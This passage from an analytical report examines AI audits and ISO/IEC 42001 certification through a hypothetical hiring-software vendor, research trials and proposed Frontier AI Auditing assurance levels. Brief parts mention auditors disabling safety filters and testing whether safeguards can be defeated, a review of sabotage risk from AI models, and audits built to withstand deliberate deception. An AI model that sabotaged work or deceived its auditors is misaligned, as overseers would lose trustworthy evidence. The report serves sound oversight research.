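If the product was in scope, the auditors could have asked for the impact assessment, checked whether Pellworth monitored its rankings and looked at how it handled complaints from applicants. They did not have to run the software, so the unfair rankings alone would not prove that they had done their job badly.

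To go further, an investigator would need the audit plan and report, which are normally confidential. In the DigiNotar case a regulator could demand the report, but the report did not show conclusively what the auditors had checked. A buyer such as the hospital group could avoid some of this trouble by requiring Pellworth, in its contract, to hand over its latest audit plan and report after a serious incident.

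### Why cases cannot give a failure rate

One well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that accredited audits always catch elementary weaknesses. It can't be used to estimate how often audits miss them, because detailed reports are rarely written about certified companies where nothing went wrong.

The number of such cases can also be misleading. After the Target breach, Digital Transactions described a growing list of retailers and payment processors that said they had passed their annual inspection less than a year before a breach. Suppose 950 of 1,000 large retailers pass the inspection, and passing halves the yearly risk of a breach from 4% to 2%. In a typical year, 19 of the retailers that passed and two of the other 50 would have a breach. About 90% of the breached retailers would have passed, even though passing halves the risk.

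For AI, the bias is in the opposite direction. Few companies hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so most AI incidents will happen at companies without one, whether or not certification is effective.

After the DigiNotar break-in, Logius arranged security tests and self-assessments at the other issuers in its scheme to see whether hackers could get in there too. Only six issuers were on the Dutch register at the start of 2012, far too few to estimate a reliable failure rate. But testing the other issuers is the right way to estimate one, because it includes companies that have not yet had a failure.

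## Trials and interviews on auditing AI

DigiNotar's auditors were accredited for management systems but not for technical audits, and certifiers working to ISO/IEC 42001 are in much the same position with AI. Researchers have begun trying out assessments on real and invented cases, and interviewing auditors, to learn what an assessor can find out about an AI system. The samples are small and none of the trials followed an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 audit, but the studies give some idea of what an assessor can learn from documents and interviews and what requires testing.

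### An assessment built on interviews

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) introduces a process for judging both how an organisation built an AI system and how well the system turned out. The assessor interviews people in six roles, from senior leaders to members of the public whom the system affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor grades each stage, from the first idea to monitoring after launch, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading", then gives the whole system one of four ratings. The lowest rating means the assessor did not have enough access to judge, which is useful because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not have to disclose what the client withheld.

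Two members of the team tried the process on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. The other helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, where they spoke to seven people, including three who used the system.

The interviews uncovered some serious problems. A leader at the private firm said the tagging tool came from pressure within the business to show that it was doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the project was feasible. Nobody had properly consulted the intended users, who disliked the tool, and the firm never deployed it. At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the model affected people seeking homes but had no way to find out. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could plausibly learn these things by interviewing the same people.

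The team did not collect data, performance results or documentation for either system, so the pilots covered only half of what the process is for. On the framework's own scale, both systems arguably deserved the rating for inadequate access. The pilots can't show whether the housing model treated applicants fairly.

Six outside experts generally thought the process was sound and usable, but they had seen only a ten-minute presentation of it. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with submitting to a third-party assessment. Kim and colleagues reasonably describe their evidence as exploratory. Part of their funding came through a university centre sponsored by PwC, which sells audits.

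### A self-assessment that ran the model

Autischer and colleagues had the access that the other team lacked, because they assessed software they had rebuilt themselves. The software recognises emotions in faces and controls an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's expression. They used a catalogue of questions for individual AI systems from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue covers six dimensions of trustworthiness. They completed two, reliability and fairness, and left out others for lack of time.

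The model chose among four emotions and was right about 54% of the time, roughly twice as often as guessing. The original documentation reported accuracy, and by that measure the model looked tolerable. When the researchers ran it, they found that its average confidence in its answers was about 27%, barely above the 25% of a model with no preference. Its entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads probability across the options, was 1.38, just below the maximum of 1.39 for four options. An auditor who read only the documentation would have had no reason to suspect such low confidence.

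The training data also lacked any record of people's age, sex or race, which made it impossible to assess fairness. The researchers used software to estimate these characteristics, added more varied images and built a larger model.

| Measure | Rebuilt original | Improved model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 68% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 79% |
| Accuracy for white, Asian and African-American faces | Not reported | Nearly 70%, 67% and 62% |
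| Accuracy for people aged 70 or over | Not reported | 46% |

The improved model passed on both dimensions. The developers considered the gap between racial groups acceptable. They did not fix the weakness with older faces because they could not find more data and older people were not the installation's main audience. These decisions may be sensible for an art installation, but the developers were judging a system they had built themselves.

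An outsider might also have questioned whether the rise in confidence from 27% to 79% made the model more reliable, as Autischer and colleagues say it did. Ideally, a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The original model was underconfident, and the new one, which is right 68% of the time, is overconfident by about 11 percentage points. This hardly matters in an art installation, but a recruiter who trusted an overconfident ranking in Pellworth's software might not read the rejected applications.

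The developers could establish a good deal on their own, including faults they had an interest in not finding, but they could not give an independent view of where to set the pass marks. Their assessment also had no legal force under the EU AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard.

### Two readings of the same audit evidence

The trial closest to an ISO/IEC 42001 audit used an imaginary company, Meridian Robotics, which operates mobile robots. In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) split clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions and wrote a set of internal documents for the company. The documents describe good physical safety, such as an independent emergency stop, but poor control of AI. For example, nobody monitored how the AI models performed in use. The company had also left the network that carried stop commands to the robots outside the scope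 of its management system.

They first judged each answer as an auditor would. Meridian conformed on 143 of the 159 questions (90%). They then scored the practice behind each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities and averaged three of them: whether the company monitored the practice, improved it, and coordinated it across the parts of the robot system. Only 49 of the 143 conforming answers (34%) averaged at least 2.5, the threshold for "high assurance". Four other ways of setting the threshold gave shares from 22% to 46%.

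The trial by Surve and colleagues compares a strict reading of audit evidence with a more demanding one. Both readings used the same invented paperwork, and no one tested a robot. The trial does not show that two thirds of what an ISO/IEC 42001 audit approves is weak, because Surve and colleagues produced the evidence, the scoring rules and the scores themselves. Meridian also had seven major nonconformities, which would have held up its certificate.

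Surve and colleagues assigned 127 of the 159 questions to governance and only 32 to a particular part of the robot system, such as its sensors, decision-making or human supervisors. Another analyst might have divided them differently. Still, if about four fifths of the standard's core requirements concern the organisation as a whole, an auditor who covers them evenly will spend little time on any one technical component.

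Surve and colleagues also applied the method to a real accident. In October 2023, a vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise in San Francisco. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. Regulators later faulted Cruise for giving incomplete information about the accident.

Public records were enough to answer 51 of the 159 questions, and 50 of those answers were nonconformities, as expected, since investigators write about what went wrong. Similar verdicts can call for very different repairs. Cruise's poor disclosure and its car's pulling over were both rated major nonconformities. Managers could fix the first with better reporting rules, but the second required changing the driving software and testing the changes.

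The exercise can't show whether certification would have prevented the accident. ISO/IEC 42001 came out two months later, and the researchers knew what had failed when they scored the evidence. In a fairer test, researchers would give several audit teams the files of a working company and compare each team's findings with the results of technical tests run by other people. This would also show whether the auditors agreed with one another, which the current method does not show.

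### What is known about auditors' skills

Kim and colleagues report that a 2022 survey of the AI audit field by Costanza-Chock and colleagues found the standards available to auditors minimal at best. Later research found auditors converging on the EU AI Act and NIST's framework, but Kim and colleagues consider both still quite broad.

Auditing AI also takes an unusual mix of skills. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) lists audit theory, general IT, ethics, law, knowledge of the client's industry and deep technical knowledge of AI, and concludes that one person is unlikely to have them all. ISO/IEC 42006 deals with this by letting much of the required knowledge be spread across a team.

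An auditor's job title is a poor guide to their skills. *AI auditing* (2024) found a wide range of technical competence even among auditors working in the same domain. Auditors from campaigning organisations tended to be good at communicating their findings but sometimes lacked the capacity for complex statistics. At a certifier, the more common gap may be in machine learning, since the staff already know how to run an audit.

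Auditors have many software tools to help them, but many are unproven. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) catalogued 390 tools used or intended for AI audits and drew on interviews with 35 practitioners at 24 organisations. Another review, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that about two thirds of the responsible AI tools it covered came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

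Some of the skills auditors need are not technical. One user of the housing model told Kim and colleagues that the questions were so unlike their usual way of thinking that they doubted their answers had helped. An auditor who can't rephrase a question about "model monitoring" for a housing officer, or for Pellworth's customer-support staff, will miss what those people know. Three of the six experts also thought that assessors' skills or inconsistent judgements could lead to errors.

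Interviews can't show how many faults an auditor would catch. Researchers testing website seals used a better method, planting 12 flaws in an online shop, and it should work for AI. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) at least studied auditors at work, to see how help from AI changed what they did. It then showed the auditors' records to four e-commerce practitioners and asked what else they would need to know before acting on a finding. Four people from one industry are too few to generalise from, but the question is worth asking about certification audits, whose reports mostly go to the client.

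### Certifying people, processes or firms

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) compared three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance, which includes testing, auditing and similar services. The options were to certify professionals, certify processes such as bias audits, or accredit the firms that provide assurance.

The officials chose to start by certifying professionals. Certifying processes would be slow and expensive, could suggest that experts agreed on best practice when they did not, and would make it harder for firms to update their methods. Requirements for accrediting firms would be hard to write because firms offer so many different services. The officials acknowledged that before people can be certified, someone must decide what they need to know. Existing certificates in AI assurance were hard to judge, and no UKAS-accredited organisation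 issued any of them.

UKAS was already piloting accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certification at the time, and presents it as part of putting the roadmap into practice. This is compatible with the officials' reasoning, since the pilot covered a single service with a published standard behind it. But their doubts about skills also apply to certifiers, because accreditation can't create expertise that the labour market lacks.

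Progress has been slow. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that a consortium to develop the profession was launching by June 2026. Its first-year task was to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework. Both were still in progress in September, and techUK's *One year on* (2026) reports that the sector has no agreed competency framework or professional body. techUK represents technology companies, including some that sell assurance, so it has little reason to exaggerate the sector's weaknesses.

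### Graded audits for frontier developers

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Miles Brundage and colleagues propose a different kind of audit for the companies that build the most capable models. Auditors would use one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to state how much confidence a reader can place in their conclusions. The level would depend mainly on what the auditors could see and how long they had.

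At AAL-1, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one AI system. They can query several versions of it, switch off some of its safety filters and run private tests for dangerous abilities, such as writing code for cyberattacks. They still take most of the company's statements on trust. At AAL-2, which takes months, they see some of the model's inner workings and samples of its training logs. They repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

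AAL-3 would give auditors full access over several years, and someone other than the audited company would have to pay them, as in the Gujarat experiment. AAL-4 is for cases where even a determined attempt at deception must fail, such as checking a treaty between the United States and China. In January 2026 the authors considered neither level feasible yet. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, but called these estimates very uncertain. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and the authors count this review among the first AAL-1 audits.

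The proposal's levels would let a reader distinguish a three-week test of one model from a six-month investigation of a company. Illinois's audit law and the White House agreement would mean little to outsiders without such a label. Several of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, and these organisations would presumably gain business if developers adopted the proposal.

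An ISO/IEC 42001 audit doesn't fit on this scale. It looks at more of the organisation than AAL-1 requires, but the auditors need not test anything. Brundage and colleagues would probably approve of the breadth, because they warn that an audit can be right about the model it examined and still mislead readers about the company, for example if the company runs a riskier version internally. A certificate with a narrow scope can mislead readers in the same way.

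### Reviews of companies' own safety frameworks

Frontier developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Twelve companies had one by May 2025. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that outsiders check whether a company follows its framework. Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to such reviews.

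The reviewer does not judge whether the framework is good enough, so a company with a weak framework could pass. ISO/IEC 42001 has a similar weakness, because Pellworth sets its own risk criteria. But outsiders can read and criticise a published framework, whereas Pellworth may never publish its criteria.

Vague promises are also hard to audit. OpenAI's first framework described its own risk thresholds as speculative, and a reviewer can hardly check a threshold that may change. Homewood and colleagues suggest turning each promise into specific controls. For example, to show that its safety case (its written argument that a model is safe) stays accurate after release, a company might name two people to monitor it and hold a meeting after every release. These controls resemble those of a management system and have the same limitation, since the meeting can take place without anyone noticing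 that the safety case is wrong.

They also judge that the large accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but have little expertise in frontier AI, while specialist evaluators such as METR have that expertise but no experience of compliance reviews. They favour combining the two as reviewers, which would also be a sensible way to staff a certification audit of a company that builds its own models.

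| | ISO/IEC 42001 audit | AAL-1 audit | AAL-2 audit | Framework compliance review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Documents, records and staff; the client may withhold code or data if the certifier can manage without them | Several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Some model internals, training logs, decision records and staff in several departments | From organisation charts and board minutes up to system logs and the models |
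| Testing | Permitted but not required | The auditor's own tests, with limited attempts to defeat the safeguards | Repeats of company tests and longer attacks | Possible in the most thorough version |
| Frequency | Every year, with a full audit every three years | One period of weeks or a few months | Months, with some continuing checks | On no fixed schedule, every 12 months, or before events such as a release |
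| Publication | The certificate and its scope; the report stays confidential | A summary or redacted report, stating the level | The same | From a bare announcement to a summary report |

The first column describes rules that certifiers already follow, but the last three are mostly proposals. Companies may agree to less access than these proposals call for. A minimal framework review, with a few high-level documents and a one-line announcement, would give outsiders less than an accredited certificate does.

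### What system tests need from a management system

The trials give some reasons for a company not to skip certification and spend the money on testing, although the comparison could suggest doing so. Both organisations that Kim and colleagues visited had lost knowledge as staff changed. Three successive teams had worked on the housing model, and one user struggled to answer questions about work done long before. Autischer and colleagues could not test fairness until they created demographic records that the original developers had never kept.

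If the hospital group hires a specialist to test Pellworth's ranking software for bias against applicants with career breaks, the specialist needs to know which version the hospital will use, what data Pellworth trained it on and which settings affect the ranking. If the test finds bias, someone at Pellworth must have the authority to delay the next release, and someone must check later that the correction worked. A management system that meets ISO/IEC 42001 should provide most of this. A company without these routines may pass a test in March and not know in September whether the result still applies.

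*Frontier AI Auditing* gives governance a similar role. Auditors can better judge how far to trust a document when they know who wrote it and what incentives that person had. An AAL-2 audit also relies on records of past decisions and incidents, which a working management system should already have produced.

This is a good argument for having the management system but a weaker one for certifying it, since a company can keep excellent records without paying a certifier. Some American factories, for example, had working environmental systems and no certificate. The audit adds some assurance that the records exist and that staff use them. None of these trials measured how much easier or more accurate system tests become at certified companies.

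### Models that change between audits

The main objection to yearly audits is that AI products change much faster. Brundage and colleagues think an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Even if the model itself doesn't change, a developer may alter the risk by giving it access to a new tool, loosening a filter or sending some users to a different model.

A certifier can answer that it audits the process, not the product. Pellworth's rule that two people must approve each release may stay the same for years while the software changes every month. Brundage and colleagues partly agree. They would review slow-moving matters such as governance once or twice a year, look at releases and serious incidents when they occur, and monitor a system's behaviour continuously. A yearly ISO/IEC 42001 audit fits the first of these schedules well enough.

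The answer works only if Pellworth follows its process between visits. Suppose it retrains the software every month and skips the bias test before two of the year's 12 releases. An auditor who picks three releases at random has about a 45% chance of including at least one of those two. Even if the auditor finds one, Pellworth may have stopped using that version to rank applicants months ago.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes materially. There is no agreement on what counts as a material change for AI. Most updates fall somewhere between retraining Pellworth's ranking model, which probably should count, and correcting a spelling mistake on its results page, which should not. A certificate that lapsed with every such update would be of little use to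 the hospital.
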